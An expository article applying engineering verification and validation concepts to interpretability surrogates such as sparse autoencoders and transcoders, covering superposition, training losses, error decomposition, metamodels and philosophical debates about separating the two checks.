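# Verification and validation of interpretability surrogates for neural networks

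## What are verification, validation and interpretability surrogates?

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers make on a computer model before relying on it. Verification establishes whether the builders implemented the model correctly and computed its results accurately. Validation establishes how well the model represents its target for its intended use. Engineers developed the distinction mainly for simulations of physical systems such as aircraft and reactors, but it also applies to other models, including interpretability surrogates. An interpretability surrogate is a simpler or more readable model that stands in for all or part of a trained neural network. Researchers study it to learn how the original network works.

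### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the usual vocabulary, given in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), each output coordinate of the multiply-and-add step is a neuron, the neuron's value on a given input is its activation, and the activations of $d$ neurons form a vector in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

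Most language models have a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer changes it twice. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the plain kind just described, adds something computed from the token's own vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer $l$ roughly as follows, where $h$ runs over the attention heads:

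$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

Both steps only add to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs.

Researchers can record all of these numbers and can silence or stimulate any neuron, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). In an older vision model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a list of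 active neurons is a poor explanation if each can mean several unrelated things.

The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In one experiment, they trained a toy network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five,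 spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

This is called superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It causes interference, because when directions are not quite perpendicular, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others. Interference is less of a problem when concepts are rare, since they seldom occur together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular.

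Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with colours stored in only two dimensions. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, and each colour is the sum of its red, green and blue parts. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands at $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$. A salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, lands on the same point, so nobody can tell from the point alone which colour it represents. Allowing at most two of the three primaries at once removes the ambiguity, but then salmon and white cannot be represented.

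Recovering the concepts therefore depends on assuming sparsity, meaning that few of them are active at a time. The same paper proves limits on how many can be active in an idealised model with $d$ neurons and $n$ concepts. If the active concepts occur at random and the directions are well spread out, a simple readout identifies all of them with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of order $d/\log n$. If the readout has to work for every possible combination, the limit drops to about $\sqrt{d}$, even for very evenly spread directions.

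These results are about toy networks and idealised mathematics. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Sparse autoencoders depend on the superposition hypothesis, but a later review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), still left open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

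### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

If a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, one way to read an activation vector is to find the directions and work out which few of them are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) proposed using sparse autoencoders to do this. At about the same time, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. Later sparse autoencoders were much larger, and Sharkey and colleagues cite one for GPT-4 with 16 million units.

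These units are the surrogate's features. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for the thing in the network, while people who train sparse autoencoders use it for the unit they hope will match that thing. Some writers call the unit a "latent" to avoid this ambiguity. Separate terms are safer, with "concepts" for the network and "features" for the surrogate, because the two may not match.

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives them in the standard form:

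$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ feature activations, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. The encoder multiplies that row by $x$, adds a constant from $b_{\text{enc}}$ and, if $\sigma$ is ReLU, sets negative results to zero, so most features can be zero on any given input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt vector, and the full set of columns is called the dictionary. The decoder scales each column by its feature's activation, then adds the scaled columns and $b_{\text{dec}}$.

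Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants so as to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large collection of activations. *Latent Terms* (2026) has the basic version, here with $f(x)$ for the feature activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the feature activations. Researchers choose the multiplier $\lambda$, and a larger value tends to make the autoencoder use fewer features but copy its input less accurately.

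Because the penalty counts the size of each activation, training can lower the loss by making active features weaker than they should be. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this as a shrinkage bias that damages the recovered concepts. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the entries in the code. In both versions, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, squared error measures only how far the rebuilt vector has moved in activation space. It does not directly measure whether someone could still predict a given property of the input from that vector. The loss also has no term for meaning, so researchers hope that sparsity will produce readable features and have to check afterwards whether it did.

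A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Dunefsky and colleagues feed it the input of an MLP and train it to predict that MLP's *output*:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

A sparse autoencoder re-describes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation. The difference matters when tracing how one feature leads to another. Suppose a feature before an MLP stands for Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps activate a feature after the MLP. With sparse autoencoders on both sides, the researcher still does not know whether English surnames would do the same in another sentence, because the MLP can behave differently on every input.

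With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer is a product of two factors:

$$z_i(x)\,\big(w_{\text{dec},i} \cdot w_{\text{enc},j}\big)$$

The first factor is how active feature $i$ is on the present input. The second is the product of its decoder column with the other feature's encoder row, so it depends only on the learned weights and is the same for all inputs. This separation makes the formula easier to read. However, the formula describes the transcoders, and it applies to the original MLPs only as far as the transcoders approximate them well, as Dunefsky and colleagues state.

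A cross-layer transcoder has features that contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. A replacement model is the original network with some of its components swapped for surrogates. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the surrogate's outputs alone, from a local one, which adds the surrogate's errors back in and so preserves the original MLP outputs.

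### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

The engineering terms "verification" and "validation" come from people who had to decide how far to trust a simulation. They simulate some events that nobody can stage as a test. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, mentions the failure of a full-scale containment building at a nuclear power plant and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block.

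The slogan that most engineers learn comes from software. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference between verification and validation as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) followed Boehm and the fluid dynamicist Frederick Blottner in describing verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". NAFEMS's *Verification and validation*, a guide for simulation engineers, uses the same pair in the past tense.

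Roache gives the example of a program that computes airflow on the assumption that air cannot be compressed. This is often a good approximation at low speeds, but not for a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20, twenty times the speed of sound. In that case, the program could solve its equations without error and its results would still disagree wildly with any experiment, because the equations are the wrong ones. Roache therefore treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics, and holds that a programmer can complete verification without any experiment.

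The formal definitions are older than Roache's paper. The Society for Computer Simulation distinguished a conceptual model, the equations and assumptions that describe a system, from a computerized model, the program that implements them. It defined verification as substantiating that the program represents the conceptual model within specified limits of accuracy. It defined validation as substantiating that the program, within its domain of applicability, matches the real system accurately enough for the intended application.

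The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published its own definitions in the 1990s. Its definition of verification covers both the implementation of the model and the solution that the program computes. The institute adopted the US Defense Modeling and Simulation Office's wording for validation, which means establishing "the degree" to which a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses" of that model.

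The phrase "the degree" in that definition means that validation should produce an estimate of error, not just a yes or no. Oberkampf and Trucano complain that people in their own field usually plotted computed results and experimental data on the same graph, saw that the two generally agreed, and declared the results validated, often without giving a figure for the error in either. Experimental data also contain errors, and Roache remarks that it is too much to expect a program to agree with wind-tunnel measurements that do not agree with each other.

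The other phrase, "intended uses", matters because a model is valid only for particular uses. A metro map, for example, works for changing trains but not for estimating the length of a walk. Roache argues that we can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a program. The incompressible-flow program may be good enough for slow air over a wing, but it may fail sooner than its user expects, because compression starts to matter at surprisingly low speeds in some manoeuvres. Anyone who says that a model is valid should therefore also state the intended use and the conditions under which they compared the model with its target.

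The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification determines whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. Solution verification determines how accurately those algorithms solve the model's equations for specified quantities of interest, such as the average pressure in some region.

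A simulation of heat in a metal bar shows the difference. The equation gives a temperature at every point of the bar, but a computer can store only finitely many numbers, so the program works on a grid of points. Code verification checks the program for mistakes. If a method is "second-order accurate", halving the grid spacing should in theory cut the error to about a quarter. If the error only halves, the code probably has a mistake. Solution verification estimates, for a particular bar and grid, how far the computed temperature is from the exact solution of the equation. It is needed because even a correct program gives a poor answer on a coarse grid. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, notes that programmers generally need to do code verification once for a given set of options, while users have to repeat solution verification for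 every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

Oberkampf and Trucano express the numerical error as a sum of two parts. In simplified notation, let $u$ be the exact solution of the equations, $u_h$ the solution that the computer returns on a grid of spacing $h$, and $u_0$ the solution that the same method would approach as the grid became infinitely fine. Then

$$|u - u_h| \;\le\; |u - u_0| + |u_0 - u_h|$$

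The first term on the right is zero if the method converges to the correct solution. The second is the error from stopping at a finite grid and, in practice, from rounding and programming mistakes. Neither term involves measurements of a real bar. Validation assesses the difference between $u$ and the actual temperature.

Experts disagree about whether verification ever ends. Roache likens code verification to proving a theorem, which a programmer can complete for a fixed version of a program. Oberkampf and Trucano compare it to building a legal case, where confidence comes from accumulated evidence, because no number of passed tests can show that a program is right, though a single failure can show that it is wrong. They agree with Roache that verification should come before validation. Otherwise two errors, such as a bug and a bad assumption, may cancel out, and the result will match the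 experiment by luck.

### Calibration

Many models contain coefficients that don't come from theory. One common type of turbulence model has six, which engineers set by fitting the model to experimental data, a process called calibration. *A Rogue's Gallery of V&V Practice* (Rider, 2009) lists calibration between verification and validation, as the adjusting, or "tuning", of parameters. Some experimenters use "calibration" to mean checking the accuracy of an instrument.

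Calibration adjusts a model's parameters until the model agrees with a set of data. This is a normal and often necessary part of modelling, but the resulting agreement does not count as validation, because it is weak evidence about how the model will do anywhere else. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of measurements, even if it badly misrepresents what was measured. Roache observes that "tuning" sounds faintly pejorative, which he thinks is deserved when every new data set requires new settings and unfair when one set of values works reasonably well across many cases. An engineer needs data that played no part in the fit to tell which is true. Training a sparse autoencoder is calibration in this sense, because it adjusts millions of parameters to fit recorded activations.

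### Other meanings of the same words

Both terms have other meanings outside simulation, which can easily confuse readers who move between fields. In software engineering, the standard definitions come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Verification means checking that the product of one development phase meets the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation means testing a program for compliance with specific requirements. A payroll program that meets its written requirements can pass validation in this sense even if those requirements contain last year's tax rates. Oberkampf and Trucano found these definitions dominant in engineering as a whole and expected the ambiguity to last.

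Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a program or network has a stated property on a stated set of inputs. For example, a proof might show that an image classifier gives a certain photograph the same label under any change to its pixels that alters none of them by more than a fixed amount. Such a proof covers every case in the set, which no amount of testing can do, but it covers only the stated property. In 2002 Oberkampf and Trucano regarded this kind of proof as controversial even for ordinary software, and nobody had applied it to the kind of fluid dynamics programs they dealt with.

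In machine learning, "validation" can also refer to a portion of the data held back from training. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word this way for a split of the images whose activations are used to check the autoencoder. Holding out data guards against one danger of calibration, but the split does not specify an intended use.

Interpretability researchers mostly use "verification" and "validation" loosely. When Dunefsky and colleagues "verify" that transcoders do at least as well as sparse autoencoders, they mean that they confirmed it by experiment. One of the properties they compared was faithfulness to the original network, which an engineer would call validation. Sharkey and colleagues come closer to the engineering sense. The last step in their account of reverse engineering is "validation of descriptions", in which researchers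 test how well a hypothesis about some component predicts the network's behaviour. They add that researchers have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

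## How do the two questions apply when the target is itself a program?

A sparse autoencoder is compared with another program, the original network, rather than with a physical object like the metal bar in an engineer's simulation. The engineering terms still apply, but someone has to decide what corresponds to the equations, the computed temperatures and the bar. Interpretability papers seldom do this, so the mapping below is an interpretation, and parts of it are open to dispute.

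### From the metal bar to the sparse autoencoder

| Engineering item | Heated metal bar | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model | Heat flows from hot places to cold ones at a rate that depends on the material | Each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions |
| Mathematical problem | The heat equation for this bar, with its starting temperatures | Minimising the loss, with a chosen penalty and dictionary size |
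| Computed solution | Temperatures at the points of a grid | The trained weights |
| Reality | The bar | The original network |

Under this mapping, code verification establishes whether the training program minimises the loss its developers specified. Solution verification estimates how far the trained weights are from the weights that minimise that loss. Validation determines how well the surrogate represents the original network for a particular use.

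Oberkampf and Trucano count the equations as part of the conceptual model. With surrogates it helps to separate the two, because the assumption that few features are active does not determine a loss. Either a penalty on the size of the activations or a TopK rule can express that assumption, and they can lead to different dictionaries. Dictionary size also belongs to the mathematical problem. A larger dictionary usually allows a more accurate copy, but it poses a new problem with a new solution, whereas a finer grid brings the computed temperatures closer to the solution of the same equation.

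The Society for Computer Simulation also used the term "qualification" for judging whether the conceptual model is adequate for its intended domain. Oberkampf and Trucano set qualification aside. That is hard to do for surrogates, because it is still an open question whether real networks store concepts as sparse sums of directions, and training an autoencoder perfectly would not answer it.

Oberkampf and Trucano list five main sources of numerical error: too coarse a grid in space, too coarse a step in time, stopping an iterative procedure too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. The last three apply directly to training a surrogate. A training run can end before the loss stops falling, the hardware rounds numbers, and the code may have bugs. The closest equivalent to a coarse grid is a limited sample of activations, because the intended loss is an average over everything the network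 might process and training uses only some of it.

The mapping is less neat in one respect, because the autoencoder's problem depends on the target's data from the start. The loss measures the mismatch between the network's activations and the surrogate's copy of them, so nobody can state the problem without running the network. An engineer, by contrast, can write down and solve the heat equation after measuring a few properties of the bar, such as its conductivity.

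### A model of a model

Engineers have long built simple models of complicated programs. Kleijnen (1997), in *Experimental Design for Sensitivity Analysis, Optimization and Validation of Simulation Models*, defines a metamodel as a model of a simulation model. A metamodel is typically a short polynomial that approximates how the simulation's outputs depend on its inputs. One of his cases is a simulation of production planning in a Dutch steel tube factory. The simulation had 14 decision variables and needed six hours of computing for each combination of settings.

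A metamodel can be much simpler than the program it approximates. Haman and Miller (2022), in *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data*, describe a US Navy torpedo simulator that runs in real time on a large room full of computers connected to a torpedo's motherboard. A metamodel of it could be a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into the probability of a hit. They remark that one could describe the whole fitted formula in a short email.

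Such a formula has two targets: the simulation and the thing the simulation represents, which Sargent and Kleijnen (2000) call the "problem entity". They propose validating a metamodel against both, and they distinguish validating a metamodel from fitting it. The formula in the email might reproduce the simulator's hit rates very well and still be wrong about torpedoes if the simulator misrepresents how sound travels under water. Haman and Miller call a metamodel "a surrogate of a surrogate" and conclude that it will never replace live tests.

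A surrogate for a neural network can also be compared with two targets, the network and the world. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A surrogate with a feature that connects "capital of Australia" to Sydney is right about the network, even though it is wrong about Australia. A surrogate that connects the phrase to Canberra, the actual capital, misrepresents the network and would be useless to someone trying to find the source of the mistake.

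In most interpretability research, the network is the only target. The world also becomes a target when someone uses a network to learn about the world, for example by studying a medical image classifier to discover an unknown sign of disease. The surrogate must then be validated against the classifier, and the classifier against patients. A good result in the first validation cannot make up for a bad result in the second.

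*A Methodology for Fitting and Validating Metamodels in Simulation* (1997) lists four possible goals for a metamodel: understanding, prediction, optimisation, and verification and validation of the simulation itself. Haman and Miller recommend the last use because experts can look at the simple formula and notice that the simulation predicts something implausible. A surrogate can help find faults in a network in the same way, but only if the faults it shows come from the network rather than from the surrogate.

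Kleijnen's metamodels use only the simulation's inputs and outputs. An interpretability surrogate such as a sparse autoencoder learns from activations inside the network. Its users generally want to know how the network reaches a result, so they also need it to be mechanistically faithful.

### Is agreement with the network verification or validation?

Suppose a surrogate reproduces a network's outputs to within 1% on a million inputs. There is a good case for calling this verification. Engineers verify a program by comparing its results with highly accurate solutions, and the network's own output is as accurate a reference as anyone could want. Oberkampf and Trucano write the gap between nature and a computed result as a sum of differences. With $u_{\text{exp}}$ for the value measured in an experiment, and $u$ and $u_h$ as before for the exact and the computed solution of the equations,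 it is

$$u_{\text{nature}} - u_h = (u_{\text{nature}} - u_{\text{exp}}) + (u_{\text{exp}} - u) + (u - u_h)$$

The difference $u_{\text{nature}} - u_{\text{exp}}$ is measurement error, which takes up much of the effort in ordinary validation. With a network it almost disappears, because a researcher can read any activation to the last stored digit and repeat the run as often as necessary, with at most tiny rounding differences. Roache held that a programmer can complete verification without any experiment, and comparing two programs seems to fit that description.

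Engineers are also wary of treating comparisons between programs as validation. Rider (2014) lists code-to-code comparison among seven "deadly sins" of verification and validation, and recommends analytic solutions and experimental data instead. Practice is less strict, though. In *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, the philosophers of science Jebeile and Ardourel describe comparison with already validated codes as a way to compensate for a lack of measurements.

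The argument that comparing a surrogate with its network is validation rests on the definitions. Verification compares a program with its developer's conceptual description. The developer of a sparse autoencoder describes activations as sparse sums of directions, and that description is not the network. Training produced the network's algorithm without anyone writing it down, and researchers build surrogates because they do not know what it is. The network therefore has the role of the metal bar. Comparing two simulations of a bar is a problem because neither is the bar, but that objection does not apply when one of the two programs is the target.

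A small example shows why the label matters. Suppose part of a network computes $x^2$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the surrogate has to be a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error is exactly

$$\hat{y} = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The line has an explained variance of about 0.94, but at $x = 0$ it gives $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ where the network gives 0. There is no bug and the computed solution is exact, so the disagreement comes entirely from the assumption that a line would be adequate. Someone who regarded it as a failure of verification would look for a programming mistake or train for longer, and neither could help.

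The example also shows why the intended use matters. The line puts all inputs in the same order as the network does, so it works perfectly for ranking them. But it estimates small values badly, and near zero it even has the wrong sign. Unlike the usual definition of verification, the definition of validation refers to intended uses. The contrast is not absolute, since Rider points out that the accuracy a numerical solution needs also depends on the application.

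Whether comparing two programs is verification or validation depends on what the developer set out to build. If the developer is rewriting a network in another programming language, the network itself is the conceptual description, so any disagreement is a defect in the implementation, and comparing the two programs is verification.

According to Oberkampf and Trucano, engineers generally demand more accuracy in verification than in validation, so calling agreement with the network "validation" could encourage researchers to accept rough agreement where an exact check was possible. With a small enough network, formal verification might even prove that a surrogate's output stays within a fixed distance of the network's for every input in some set. Nobody could prove this about a model of a physical object such as a metal bar. The word "valid" can also mislead readers into thinking that the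 surrogate is right about the world. Researchers can avoid that by naming the target, and they can use strict checks under either label. Calling the agreement "verification" creates a problem that is harder to fix, because it classifies wrong assumptions as numerical error.

### Splitting the error

Oberkampf and Trucano's sum has a counterpart for surrogates. Choose a quantity of interest $Q$, for example how many percentage points the probability of a certain answer falls when a researcher removes a concept. Let $f$ be the original network, $e^*$ the exact minimiser of the surrogate's loss, and $\hat{e}$ the surrogate that training actually produced. Then

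$$Q(\hat{e}) - Q(f) = \big[Q(\hat{e}) - Q(e^*)\big] + \big[Q(e^*) - Q(f)\big]$$

The bracket with $\hat{e}$ and $e^*$ is the training error. It comes from imperfect optimisation, limited data, rounding and bugs, and it is the business of verification. The bracket with $e^*$ and $f$ is the modelling error, which would remain even if training were perfect. Validation is meant to assess it. Since the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes,

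$$|Q(\hat{e}) - Q(f)| \le |Q(\hat{e}) - Q(e^*)| + |Q(e^*) - Q(f)|$$

If both errors are small, the surrogate must be close to the network, but a surrogate can also be close without both errors being small. The table gives invented values for three surrogates of the same network.

| Surrogate | $Q(f)$ | $Q(e^*)$ | $Q(\hat{e})$ | Training error | Modelling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
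| A | 10 | 13 | 10.2 | −2.8 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 10 | 10.1 | 13 | +2.9 | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| C | 10 | 12.9 | 13 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.0 |

Surrogate A is within 2% of the network only because two errors nearly cancel. The minimiser of its loss is wrong by 3, and poor training happened to pull the result back by 2.8. The inequality guarantees only that the total error is at most 5.8, the sum of the two errors' sizes. Training A for longer would tend to move its answer from 10.2 towards 13, so it would agree less well with the network. A researcher who kept whichever version agreed best would stop training early and not discover the cancellation.

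The two errors might not cancel on another kind of input. If the modelling error were again +3 but the training error only −0.5, A would be wrong by 2.5, and the earlier test would not have revealed this.

B and C have the same total error, but B needs better training, while C needs a different loss or a different kind of surrogate and would not benefit from more training. Comparing them with the network gives only the total error, so it can't show which repair each one needs. This is another reason to do verification before validation.

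### When there is no single exact solution

The split assumes that the loss has one exact minimiser and that someone can find it. Both assumptions hold for the straight line, where a textbook formula gives the minimiser. Sparse autoencoders fit these assumptions less well.

The basic loss has no minimiser unless the developer adds a condition. In any ReLU autoencoder with active features, the developer can divide each feature's encoder row and constant by 10 and multiply its decoder column by 10. Every feature activation is then a tenth as large, so the penalty falls by 90%, while the rebuilt vector stays the same. Repeating this lowers the loss each time, so no autoencoder has the lowest loss. Developers can prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column, and that condition is then part of the mathematical problem.

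Even with the condition, there may be many minimisers. Some differ only in harmless ways, such as the order in which they list the same features, but others give different explanations. If activations in two dimensions are spread evenly in all directions, rotating a whole autoencoder by any angle leaves its average loss unchanged, so the data don't determine which set of directions to use. Suppose two minimisers give $Q$ the values 9 and 13. A trained surrogate with $Q = 10.2$ has a training error of +1.2 relative to the first and −2.8 relative to the second. Since the training error has no single value, an honest report would give the range.

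Finding a minimiser is also difficult. Researchers train surrogates by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss but is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point. They can train for longer or from other random starting points and see whether $Q$ changes. Engineers do a similar test with finer grids, but they have a theory that predicts how fast the error should shrink, and researchers training surrogates do not.

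Such tests can mislead even with that theory, as Rider shows with a calculation for a nuclear reactor. A program called Fuego computed a pressure difference of 31.8 kilopascals on a coarse grid, 24.6 on a medium grid and 24.4 on a fine grid, so its result appeared to have converged. Another program, Drekar, gave 26.7, 23.8 and 22.0 on the same grids, which extrapolates to about 17.4. Fuego's results implied that its error shrank with the sixteenth power of the grid spacing, which Rider calls absurd. Two published formulas give 95% error bounds of 80 pascals and 18.6 kilopascals for Fuego's result, which differ by a factor of more than two hundred. Likewise, if a surrogate's $Q$ barely changes between two long training runs, that is only weak evidence that the surrogate is close to an exact minimiser. Researchers can measure the gap more directly on artificial data whose features they chose.

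### Explanations as surrogates for chosen questions

Méloux and colleagues consider non-uniqueness the deeper statistical problem of interpretability. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they recall a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a very large number of spots without correcting for chance hits. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar effect with BERT, a language model, by giving it random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive.

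They propose to treat every explanation as a surrogate model that answers queries about the network. A query might be "What would the network output if someone set this activation to 5?" Three choices define an interpretability task:

- $\mu$, a probability distribution over queries, which fixes what the explanation has to get right
- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of surrogates that count as admissible explanations
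- $D$, a measure of the discrepancy between a surrogate's answer and the true one

If $q(f)$ is the answer that the network gives to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer of surrogate $e$, the surrogate's risk is its average discrepancy:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(f),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Existing scores are special cases of this scheme. To test a claim that a small circuit inside a network is responsible for some behaviour, researchers often remove everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output changes. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible circuits, the queries concern the removals, and $D$ compares the outputs. The training loss of a sparse autoencoder corresponds mainly to the query "What is the activation vector on this input?", with squared distance as the discrepancy.

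In engineering terms, this makes the intended use part of the definition of a good explanation. It also reveals an error that the two-part split leaves inside the modelling error. Let $e_\mu$ be the admissible surrogate with the lowest risk on the queries that someone cares about. (Méloux and colleagues write $e^*$ for this, but here $e^*$ is the minimiser of the training loss.) The risk of the trained surrogate is then

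$$L_\mu(\hat{e}) = L_\mu(e_\mu) + \big[L_\mu(e^*) - L_\mu(e_\mu)\big] + \big[L_\mu(\hat{e}) - L_\mu(e^*)\big]$$

Méloux and colleagues call $L_\mu(e_\mu)$ the residual risk. If it is high, no admissible surrogate can answer the queries well, and the conceptual model is inadequate. The bracket with $e^*$ and $e_\mu$ is the added risk from training on one objective and using the result for another, and it cannot be negative. The bracket with $\hat{e}$ and $e^*$ is the effect of imperfect training, which can be negative, as it would be for surrogate A in the table.

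They call a task identifiable if only one surrogate has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that don't matter. They argue that most common interpretability tasks fail this condition, and they cite exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. One cause is that the admissible set is too flexible, and the remedy is to restrict it. Another is that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own, and the remedy is to use more discriminating queries, usually interventions. Asking fewer queries does not help, because when at least one surrogate answers every query exactly, removing queries cannot reduce the number that do.

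Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can choose the framework's three ingredients so that a favourite explanation wins. They require only that the researcher report the choice. The framework also excludes exploratory work and studies of whether people find an explanation usable.

They also want researchers to report how much an explanation varies across random seeds, data sets and settings. This variation gives some idea of the training error, but a programming mistake that affects every run in the same way produces no variation, so code verification is still necessary. They use "validate" to mean testing a finding against null models, such as the same network with random weights. Twenty randomised networks are enough to allow a $p$-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible $p$-value with $B$ networks is $1/(B+1)$. This test can expose a spurious finding, but it does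 not measure how accurately a surrogate represents the trained network.

### Can anyone separate the two questions?

Everything so far assumes that researchers can assess the training error and the modelling error separately. Several philosophers of science doubt that this is possible for complicated simulations.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, went further and claimed that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establishing that a model is true, which requires a closed system, where every component is known. A groundwater model is never closed, because it needs the porosity and conductivity of rock over many kilometres, and geologists have measured these only in some places and at much smaller scales. Even if its predictions match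 the observations, a different model might match them equally well, or two errors might cancel without anyone being able to tell. They did accept that people can verify closed mathematical parts of a model, such as an algorithm.

A trained network is much closer to a closed system than an aquifer is, because its developers have all its weights and can rerun it or alter any part of it. The argument from incomplete access is therefore much weaker here, although nobody can list all the inputs that users will send. The argument from non-uniqueness still applies, since full access alone does not narrow the possible explanations to one.

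Oreskes and colleagues also criticise some hydrologists for splitting their data in two, tuning the model on one half and calling the comparison with the other half "verification". The model usually matched the second half poorly, so the hydrologists adjusted it again, which made the second half part of the calibration data. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". A held-out set of activations also becomes calibration data if researchers keep consulting it while they choose the sparsity penalty.

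The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued that the two checks are inseparable. As Jebeile and Ardourel report his view, people who simulate something as complex and nonlinear as the climate can rarely give a strong mathematical argument that their program comes close to the exact solution of their equations. They try to show instead that the equations and the numerical methods *together* give results reliable enough for the purpose. If the results disagree with the data, they cannot tell whether the theory or the computation is at fault. Johannes Lenhard added that a program cannot run until its adjustable parameters have values. In his view these values are part of the model, so one cannot verify the model first and check its fit with the world afterward.

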